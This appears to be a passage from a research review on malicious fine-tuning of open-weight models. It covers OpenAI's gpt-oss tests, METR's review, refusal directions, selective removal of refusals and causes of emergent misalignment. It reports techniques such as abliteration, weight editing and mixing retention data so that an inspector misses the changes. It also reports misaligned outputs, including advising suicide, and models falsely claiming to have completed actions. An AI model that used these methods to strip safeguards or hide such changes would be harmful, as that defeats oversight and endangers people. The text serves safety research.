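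OpenAI's experiment added some skill in biology and almost none in cybersecurity. The cyber version learned too little to be a good test of side effects, as did Qwen3.8-27B in the EMERGE experiments.

### Side effects outside the tests

The evidence that gpt-oss kept its general ability is reasonably good, and it includes more than the GPQA result. The biology version improved on tests that required it to search the web, reason about experiments and write long answers, which a badly damaged model could hardly have done. The cyber version's score didn't fall on professional challenges, which each required a long series of commands. Both sets of tasks are harder tests of coherence than a multiple-choice exam.

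They don't test general ability broadly, though. The paper reports the GPQA result for the anti-refusal stage, but for the later stages it reports only that training largely preserved the model's reasoning. GPQA would also have been a poor check on the biology version, because the training data included GPQA's biology questions.

The study provides much less evidence about the other behavior an attacker might want to keep. The anti-refusal stage rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts in general, so it removed refusals broadly. OpenAI did not try to make a model that would help with biology but still refuse to help with fraud, and the main text reports no test of whether the cyber version kept its refusals on other subjects. It also reports no test of persona, so it doesn't show whether the biology version became colder, more flattering or more willing to deceive. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge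 that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure.

The study therefore supports the claim that an expert team can remove a model's refusals and raise its biology scores without an obvious loss of general ability, but not the stronger claim that such training changes nothing else.

This gap is frustrating because OpenAI rewarded right answers on difficult technical tasks, which is much closer to what a serious attacker would do than the training in EMERGE. Running EMERGE's behavioural tests on the biology version would help a lot to show whether skill training has broad side effects. OpenAI understandably did not release that version's weights, so outside researchers can't run the tests.

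### METR's review of the method

Three outside reviewers examined the method before gpt-oss came out: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account it published (METR, 2025). METR says this process didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft.

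OpenAI would consider reviewers' recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the attempt to bring out dangerous abilities or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR first saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' comments.

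METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. o3 was close to the High threshold, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might cross it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the training exercises on protocol errors, which strengthened the simulated attack where the model was weakest.

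By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and eight of the 17 overall (OpenAI counted nine). The sixth urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check the judgement that gpt-oss falls below High, though they can check how it compares with o3 and with experts.

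METR also points out a route that the assumptions about the attacker leave out. A biology start-up might do major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publish the resulting weights. An attacker could start from that model, with the retraining already paid for by someone else, and would only need to remove any remaining refusals.

The review gives some assurance that OpenAI seriously tried to bring out dangerous abilities. It provides little evidence about whether training changed the rest of the model, because none of the urgent recommendations concerned changes to the model's character or its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

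### Later releases and a moving frontier

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, because developers have to consider every version that other people might make. Developers still feature refusal rates prominently in their announcements. The abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) highlights that the open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful for judging the model as released, but of little use for judging it after someone has removed its refusals.

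Thinking Machines used malicious fine-tuning to test Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained helpful-only versions of both models, ran them on its tests of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that they provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company published no scores for these versions, so readers can't see how much ability the refusals had hidden or whether the training damaged anything.

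The test was also narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, so the result concerns unlocking existing skills rather than adding new ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) likewise says that these "refusal-suppressed variants" were meant to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards.

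OpenAI did something similar with a closed model. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it gave the outside testers several versions of its flagship, including one without biological safeguards, which let them measure ability without interference from refusals. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The testing again did not measure how much further training could add to that ability.

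Both OpenAI in 2025 and Thinking Machines in 2026 relied heavily on comparison with open models already available. This is sensible for judging one release, but the standard becomes more permissive as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to High or beyond, even if no single release made a noticeable difference.

Models have improved a great deal since then. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%. Inkling's model card lists 77.6% for Inkling and 95.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. The companies ran the test separately, so small differences mean little. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it considered all its models well below High in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a year later OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and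 delayed its next model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety testing.

British and American government institutes have since tested an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a company network. Forkast reports that it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. gpt-oss and o3 had completed none of OpenAI's five ranges without hints, but the network was different from those ranges, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

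General weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, limited gpt-oss's performance, and newer models are better at long tasks. Training a 2026 model on security puzzles might therefore add more skill than OpenAI's experiment did. It would also cost more, because newer models can be much larger. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which is more than twenty times as many as gpt-oss-120b has.

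Many attackers would have no reason to pay for this training. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the evaluation. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, The Decoder reports, so an attacker can often gain more skill by waiting for a newer open model than by fine-tuning an older one. If the newer model also complies with harmful requests, the attacker doesn't need to retrain it, and the rest of the model stays unchanged.

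## Whether refusals on other subjects survive

OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment did not settle whether a model can learn to comply with harmful requests on one subject while still refusing them on others. The answer matters mostly to attackers who expect someone to inspect the model.

Whether refusals on other subjects survive depends partly on how the model produces refusals internally. If a single internal signal triggers all of them, training that weakens the signal for hacking requests should also weaken it for hate speech requests. If different subjects have separate signals, refusals on the other subjects could survive.

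### The single-direction account

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions in that space that correspond to particular concepts. They find the refusal direction by averaging the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then taking the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

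In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that one such direction carries refusal of every kind of harmful request. The main evidence was that suppressing the direction made models answer harmful requests and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

On the simplest version of this account, a model refuses when

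$$x \cdot r > t$$

where x is the activations for a request, r is the refusal direction and t is a threshold. Training that raises the threshold would weaken refusals on every subject at once.

But fine-tuning could change x for hacking requests alone, so that x no longer points along r for those requests, and leave the model's response to everything else as it was. The 2024 results can't show whether fine-tuning does this, because the team suppressed the direction itself instead of fine-tuning the models. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) point out in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* that the team also reported refusal as one total, with no breakdown by subject.

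### Several directions, grouped by the reason for refusing

Joad and colleagues tested the account in February 2026 on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed eleven directions from different kinds of request that a model ought to decline. Some requests were harmful, such as those for help with crimes or hate speech. Others were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

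To compare two directions a and b, the team used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for crime and hate speech were almost parallel, with a similarity of 0.917. The similarity was 0.795 between crime and unqualified professional advice, but only 0.402 between crime and incomplete requests. If the model used a single direction for all refusals, every pair would be close to 1.

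The directions seem to follow the reason for refusing more than the topic. Joad and colleagues labelled each prompt by subject and found that each of the eleven kinds of refusal covered many subjects, always including politics and law. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and computed new directions from the results. In one case, pushing Gemma along the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's own limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three shifted the reason in only 4 to 7 of the 50 answers, and two didn't shift it at all.

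This finding suggests that an attacker would struggle to weaken only one kind of refusal. A model declines requests about hacking, fraud and hate speech for much the same reason, so training that weakens one of these refusals should weaken the others. The refusals most likely to survive are those where the model says it can't see a picture or needs more information, which wouldn't reassure an inspector. One of the team's experiments fits this prediction well. When they suppressed a general safety direction in Gemma, its refusals on crime and hate speech fell from 100% to 0%, but it still declined 34% to 45% of the requests that were vague, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person.

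In another of the team's experiments, however, most refusals survived when they suppressed a direction computed from only one kind of request. The hate speech direction undid 0.4% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test and the crime direction undid 14.1%, although the two directions are nearly parallel. The crime direction undid more in Llama 3 8B (39.1%) and Qwen 7B (48.3%). These figures also depend heavily on the choice of prompts, since two directions computed from the same general safety dataset undid 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. A high cosine similarity between two directions is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal will disappear together.

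### Shared and separate signals of harm

Models may combine a shared signal with separate ones. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied eleven categories of harm in three models of similar size. For each category they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in little except harmful intent, such as plans for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis or tomatoes. They then split each category's direction into two parts:

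$$v_c = a_c\, g + r_c$$

Here g is a general harm direction computed from all the categories, a_c is the amount of it in category c, and r_c is the remainder, at right angles to g.

Adding the remainder r_c to harmless requests often made the models judge them harmful when the category was hate speech or adult content, so the general signal is not the only thing that matters. The remainders for malware, fraud and economic harm had little or no effect. The order of the categories was very similar in all three models.

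Judging a request harmful didn't always lead to a refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate speech remainder raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1%.

Park and colleagues also found that adding a remainder in one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. This suggests that refusals on different subjects begin separately and then converge. If so, training could be selective only if it changed the early, separate steps and not the later, shared ones. Refusals about malware might be especially hard to weaken without affecting others, because so little of the harm signal for malware is separate.

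A model has the information needed to refuse some subjects and not others. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple classifier identified ten categories of harm from the same internal state that yields a refusal score. Given one prompt from a category and one from outside it, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise describes refusal features that several categories share but whose effects vary by category. Neither result shows whether fine-tuning would use these distinctions.

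### Adding refusals on one subject

An experiment in the opposite direction gives clearer evidence of sharing. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to make models refuse more on one subject at a time: crime, hate, health, legal advice or sexual content. Their method finds the components that contribute most to refusal on that subject and changes only those, which make up less than 5% of the model's parameters.

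Strengthening refusals on crime in Gemma-3-4B raised the model's refusal rate from 34.8% to 90.8% on harmful crime requests, and only from 0.4% to 2.8% on harmless requests. But the model also refused much more on other harmful subjects. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of request, refusals rose from 10% to 60% on health items and from 30% to 95% on legal items. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of change raised refusals on health from 50% to 90%.

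Strengthening Gemma's refusals on health raised its refusal rate on health prompts only to 50%, less than strengthening its refusals on crime did. That difference is probably due to chance, because the test has only about ten health prompts (440 prompts across 44 categories) and the team ran each experiment once. The evidence that stronger refusals on crime spread to other subjects is much stronger. Across all 440 prompts, the version of Gemma with strengthened crime refusals refused 86.8%, compared with 54.5% for the original.

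Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the spread to shared components. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected the 20% of components that mattered most for each subject. The selections for any two subjects shared about 73% of their components, whereas random selections would share 20%.

Two details weaken this explanation. The team used the same stock phrases of refusal and compliance for every subject, which would make the selections more alike. And when they trained the components that seemed to matter least, Gemma's refusals on crime still rose to 79.8%, so the model can evidently learn to refuse through other components too. The training also contained no examples of the model continuing to answer requests on other sensitive subjects, so nothing in it discouraged the new refusals from spreading.

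Compliance need not spread as readily as refusal, because several internal signals may each be enough to cause a refusal. If so, strengthening any one of them makes refusals more common, but removing refusals means dealing with all of them. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, pushing Gemma hard along the hate speech direction made it refuse every request on the test, including harmless ones, while suppressing the same direction undid almost none of its refusals.

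The starting points also differ. Gemma-3-4B originally answered most of the health requests, so a general increase in caution could make it refuse many of them. An attacker starts with requests that the model usually refuses, some of them by a wide margin. A small shift in either direction changes the cases nearest the threshold first, so a large rise in refusals on health advice is weak evidence of how easily refusals on bomb-making would fall.

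### Training compliance on one subject

Few published studies fine-tune a model to comply on one harmful subject and then separately measure its refusals on other subjects. EMERGE's refusal figures barely changed, but its training sets contained bad answers and were not designed to teach compliance with harmful requests.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether refusals on other subjects survive, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen, to comply with either cybersecurity requests or a group of dangerous requests they label "safety". They measured how often each model refused requests in seven areas. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

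| Area tested | Mistral, original | Mistral, cyber training | Mistral, safety training | Qwen, original | Qwen, cyber training | Qwen, safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 75.0 | 25.8 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 13.2 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 90.5 | 45.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 34.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
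| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 22.8 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 33.3 | 17.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 38.5 | 30.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 21.9 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 12.0 |

Training on cybersecurity had a fairly narrow effect. It removed most refusals on cybersecurity, but refusals on safety fell by only 15 to 19 points, and refusals in the other areas changed by less than 8. Training on safety had a wider effect, and in Qwen it reduced refusals on cybersecurity even more than training on cybersecurity did.

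The narrow result is surprising if refusals on malware depend mostly on a shared signal, as Park and colleagues' findings suggested they might. It fits better with a comparison Mushtaq and colleagues made inside Mistral before training, in which the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with every other area. The match is suggestive, but it rests on only two trained subjects.

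Differences in the data may explain much of the contrast. The safety prompts came from four general benchmarks, so they probably covered a wider range of harm than the cybersecurity prompts, which came from a single test suite. Training a model to comply with a varied set of dangerous requests is more likely to make it comply with everything. The team also fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights on the safety prompts but used LoRA for cybersecurity, so the comparison is fairer for Mistral, which was trained with LoRA both times. Low starting refusal rates may also hide some losses, because the rate could not fall far in a model that refused only 28% of privacy requests before fine-tuning.

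Other training has weakened refusals much more broadly with much less data. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a single request for a fake news article. Microsoft (2026) reports that this made 15 open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. In the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, compliance rose in every SORRY-Bench category, although the request didn't mention violence, crime or explicit content. Yang and colleagues found similar transfer to untrained categories in 2023.

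It isn't clear why the effects of training on one fake news request spread so widely when those of training on hundreds of cybersecurity requests didn't. The training methods, models and tests all differed, and nobody has compared the two subjects under the same conditions. Still, the fake news result shows that a narrow training set doesn't guarantee a narrow change.

An attacker can also restore refusals on other subjects by adding examples of them to the fine-tuning data. When Mushtaq and colleagues added such examples to the training that lowered refusals on safety, Mistral's refusals on bias were 96.0%, almost the original rate, while its refusals on safety stayed low at 27.7%. Qwen recovered less completely, to 85.0% on bias and 75.0% on cybersecurity, and its score on the MMLU exam was 63.0%, compared with 71.7% originally. An inspector who had the original Mistral for comparison could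 notice two other changes. The retrained model refused 99.0% of cybersecurity requests, far more than the original, and wrongly refused 11.5% of harmless ones, down from 42.0%.

The most selective result so far comes from editing a model's weights directly, without fine-tuning. Hadetskyi and colleagues, whose company wants models for authorised security testing, reduced refusals on cybersecurity in Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 100% to 7%. The edited model still refused 100% of requests for explicit content, 88% for misinformation and 44% for privacy violations. The effect was weaker on a second set of prompts, where refusals fell from 88% to 51% on cybercrime and from 100% to 88% on chemical and biological harm. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive answer could pass as compliance.

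Kimi K2 was unusual among the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited. Some models lost refusals on every subject, and others hardly changed. On average, refusals on misinformation fell more than refusals on cybercrime, although cybersecurity was the target. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but they found that a model's architecture and safety training predicted how it responded to editing better than its size did.

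## Whether a harmful skill changes the model's persona

A model can keep most of its refusals and still change character. The main reason to expect this is emergent misalignment, which a team discovered in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code but didn't mention the security flaws. Domingues and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and called for the eradication of humanity. Most of its answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

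The team also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security course. This largely prevented the broad misalignment, at least on prompts that don't resemble the training data, so the code alone can't explain the change in persona. The two versions differed in how the model treated the user. In the original, it gave flawed code to users who wanted working software, while in the course version it gave users the insecure code they asked for.

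An attacker who wants help with weapons or hacking would train on examples in which the person asking gets what they want, as in the course material, and the harm falls on somebody else. Training a model to comply with harmful requests may therefore teach it a different character than training it to harm the person who asks. If so, an attacker could add a harmful skill while changing the model's persona much less than the research on emergent misalignment suggests.

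### Complying with users and betraying them

The best evidence for this hypothesis comes from OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI left refusals out of the model's training examples, then rewarded it for answering every request, including those for cruel insults or instructions for dangerous or illegal activities. Wang and colleagues asked it 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. They found that 7% of its answers were misaligned, and that these fell into a few narrow areas.

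Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both the helpful-only model and the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. So GPT-4o could learn to comply with almost anything without becoming generally malicious, but training on a narrow set of wrong answers made it malicious whether or not it had learned to refuse.

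Pure obedience would not have produced the 7%, though. In about half of those answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were insults or reckless instructions that nobody had requested. OpenAI thinks the compliance training probably caused this, which would mean that such training can also make a model harm the person asking. When the team fine-tuned the helpful-only model further on harmless human-written data, its score rose to as much as three times the original level, mostly because it gave more answers of the same kinds.

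OpenAI also made its helpful-only model during post-training, alongside everything else an assistant learns, whereas an attacker retrains a finished model on a much smaller and more lopsided set of examples. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested something closer to the attacker's situation in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They used three methods to make two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comply with harmful requests: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning by reward, and abliteration. All three brought the models close to the top score for harmful compliance, but the side effects differed greatly. The table gives percentages. Higher is better in every row except the last, which shows how often a model accepted a made-up thing as real.

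| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, reward | Qwen, abliteration | Qwen, examples | Llama, original | Llama, reward | Llama, abliteration | Llama, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Truthfulness | 62.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 45.9 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 41.4 |
| Questions about virtue | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 80.1 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 87.4 | 35.2 |
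| Accepts made-up things | 60.8 | 98.8 | 75.5 | 96.8 | 16.0 | 97.0 | 12.5 | 98.3 |

Kabir and Tiganj also gave the models personality questionnaires written for people, including one that measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Training on examples changed the models' answers most. Reward training changed Qwen's answers little on the general questionnaires but more on the one for darker traits, and it changed Llama's answers about those traits more noticeably. Training for compliance can therefore change how a model describes itself, by an amount that depends on the method and the model.

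These results don't settle whether compliance alone changes character. The version of Llama trained on examples could barely do school maths, so its questionnaire answers may reflect damage more than personality. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they didn't match the amount of training between methods, and they didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds. They also didn't ask the open-ended questions used in research on emergent misalignment, so nobody knows whether their compliant models would act against a user who made a harmless request.

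One result supports the idea that compliance and malice are separate. After reward training, both models complied with harmful requests but still rated them as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, about as firmly as the original models did. The models trained on examples largely lost this ability to recognise harm.

Reward training gave the models one new trait that would annoy an attacker. They claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing, and they invented information about things that don't exist. A model that never refuses its user may also never admit ignorance. A short round of further training cut the rate at which the models accepted made-up things as real to 2.0% in Llama and 78.8% in Qwen. Both models still complied with harmful requests, so this side effect isn't a dependable obstacle to attackers.

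### The persona account

One of Wang and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The persona account explains this kind of leap as follows:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many sorts of writer, because it can predict the next word better if it can tell what sort of person is writing.
2. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the model's default.
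3. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards text that this character would rarely write. The model could learn a long list of wrong facts about cars, but it can also fit the examples by shifting its default toward a reckless or malicious character that it already knows how to imitate.
4. The default character affects answers on every subject, so the shift appears everywhere.

The third step resembles weighing evidence about who wrote the training data. In the notation of probability, with D for the data,

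$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{malicious})}{P(D \mid \text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}$$

Training may have an effect similar to this formula's, though the model doesn't calculate it. A helpful assistant would almost never plant a security flaw in a customer's program, so the first fraction on the right is large for the undisclosed flaws and pushes the model toward a malicious character. But a helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so the fraction is close to one for the course material and the default character doesn't change.

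For weapons or hacking data, the account's prediction depends on how the requests are framed. If they look like authorised security testing, helpful answers are weak evidence of the assistant's character. If the users say they want to hurt people, an assistant trained to refuse would rarely answer, so the answers are evidence of a different character. That character might be malicious or just obedient, like OpenAI's helpful-only model.

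Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad answers and tested which ones controlled misalignment. The strongest was what they called the "toxic persona" feature, which responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. When the team rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

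The team found these features by studying models that were already misaligned, so training might have created the link between them and the bad behaviour. The July 2026 experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoided this problem by locating the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training.

The researcher had the model process the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. The researcher did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and got a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Most of the shared part lay outside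 the directions for writing style, so tone alone doesn't explain the overlap.

In the main test, the researcher removed the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on reckless advice:

$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

Here x is the activations at one layer, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The new activations x′ have no component in that subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reckless advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. With the subspace removed, 0.0% were misaligned, compared with 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed instead.

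The researcher also did the reverse, adding the persona direction at increasing strength to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, well above the rate that fine-tuning had produced. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no such effect.

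These two results are strong evidence that a reckless character already present in this model can carry broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence on whether a skill can change while the character stays fixed, because removing the subspace also removed the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model's score for giving reckless advice on the trained subject fell from 0.902 to zero. Giving reckless advice may just be part of being a reckless character, in which case it had to disappear. Accurate chemistry or working attack code might not depend on that character at all, but the experiment didn't include any such skill.

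The experiment also used only one model. Removing the subspace from a model that had already learned to be misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Something else must be able to sustain the bad behaviour after training, unless removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

### Collapse of the ability to hold a persona

According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so it can't show which one is right, and more than one could be right.

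*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent and maintain characters. This would make the model worse at keeping any character distinct and stable, including those a user asks it to play. The persona account instead predicts that the model consistently plays a darker character.

Researchers compared the original versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code. Each model played 100 people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered each question ten times as each person. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on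 secure code.

Answers also became less stable. Costa and Vicente measured stability as the inverse of how much a character's answer to the same question varied over the ten attempts. On average, it fell by 75% after training on insecure code. GPT-4o's answers then ranged over at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two combinations after training on secure code and none in the original model. A character who strongly agrees with a moral statement in one conversation and strongly disagrees with it in the next isn't consistently villainous.

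General damage to the models doesn't explain this well. None of the four showed a clear loss on a sample of MMLU exam questions. GPT-4o also got all 300 answers right on a simple table lookup task, so it could still follow instructions about answer format.

But secure code reduced stability by 60%, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning on code rather than from the flaws in it. The internal evidence is also modest. In one of the Qwen models, the activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer effective directions after training on insecure code. At the last layer, the number of directions was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was about half a percentage point.

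If the model's persona does collapse when it is trained on a harmful skill, exam scores won't show it. An attacker who only wants answers to technical questions might never notice. But one who needs the model to keep up a false identity through a long conversation would probably find it less reliable.

### Training against the model's own beliefs

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that dishonesty causes the persona change. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd, and trained a separate model on each. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment was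 higher when the original model gave the trained answers a lower probability of being true.

The absurd answers might have taught the model to act like a joker or a contrarian, which would fit the persona account just as well. A second experiment partly addresses this possibility. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts from recent events and trained models to assert a false version of each. They generated two versions of the training answers. For one, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a detailed story in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training. The answers written with the story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

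They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to estimate how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the real fact as true:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A high value means the model asserts the false claim while its activations still favour the real fact. In the models trained without the story, this value correlated with misalignment at 0.96, excluding one fact that didn't fit. Before fine-tuning, the team also scored the training data for traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness. Both versions scored about equally high, so the scores didn't predict which would do more damage. This is a problem for screening data by its apparent persona.

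The belief account can also explain why the course material was mostly harmless. An assistant that presents flawed code as sound is making a kind of false assertion, which it doesn't do when the user asked for flawed code. In most training examples where the assistant betrays users, it also deceives them, so the distinction that matters may be between honesty and dishonesty rather than between complying with users and harming them.

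This would help an attacker with accurate data, because a model that learns true chemistry isn't asserting anything it represents as false. However, the experiments covered facts that contradict what the model had already learned. A new skill often consists of information the model didn't previously represent as true or false, a case Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave for future work.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In EMERGE, training on wrong maths solutions left the usual misalignment rate at zero. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a different model and a learning rate five times as high, so their training probably changed the model more.

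### Erosion of earlier training

The remaining explanation is that fine-tuning may wear away the post-training that made the model well behaved, letting habits from pretraining return. This would not require the model to adopt a new persona.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. He measured how likely each version was to produce an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous people. The original chat model was much less likely to produce it than the other two, which had similar probabilities.

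Fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned doesn't just undo its post-training, though it may bring back some of the base model's behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models' scores with their base models' scores on the same questions. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven misaligned models had clearly different average scores from the base model. The correlation across questions averaged 0.30, so the base model's scores would account for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores.

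OpenAI's comparison with a helpful-only GPT-4o also fits this account poorly. That model had no refusal training to lose, yet fine-tuning on bad advice made it as misaligned as the ordinary version. Fine-tuning could still erode other things post-training teaches, such as being honest and considerate.

Giordani also compared the weight changes that training would make for the same flawed code when its flaws were undisclosed and when it was presented as course material. The changes for the two settings often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which suggests that the purpose of the code matters from the start. But he subtracted an average from each set of changes before comparing them. If that average covered both settings, even a small consistent difference between them would look like opposition.

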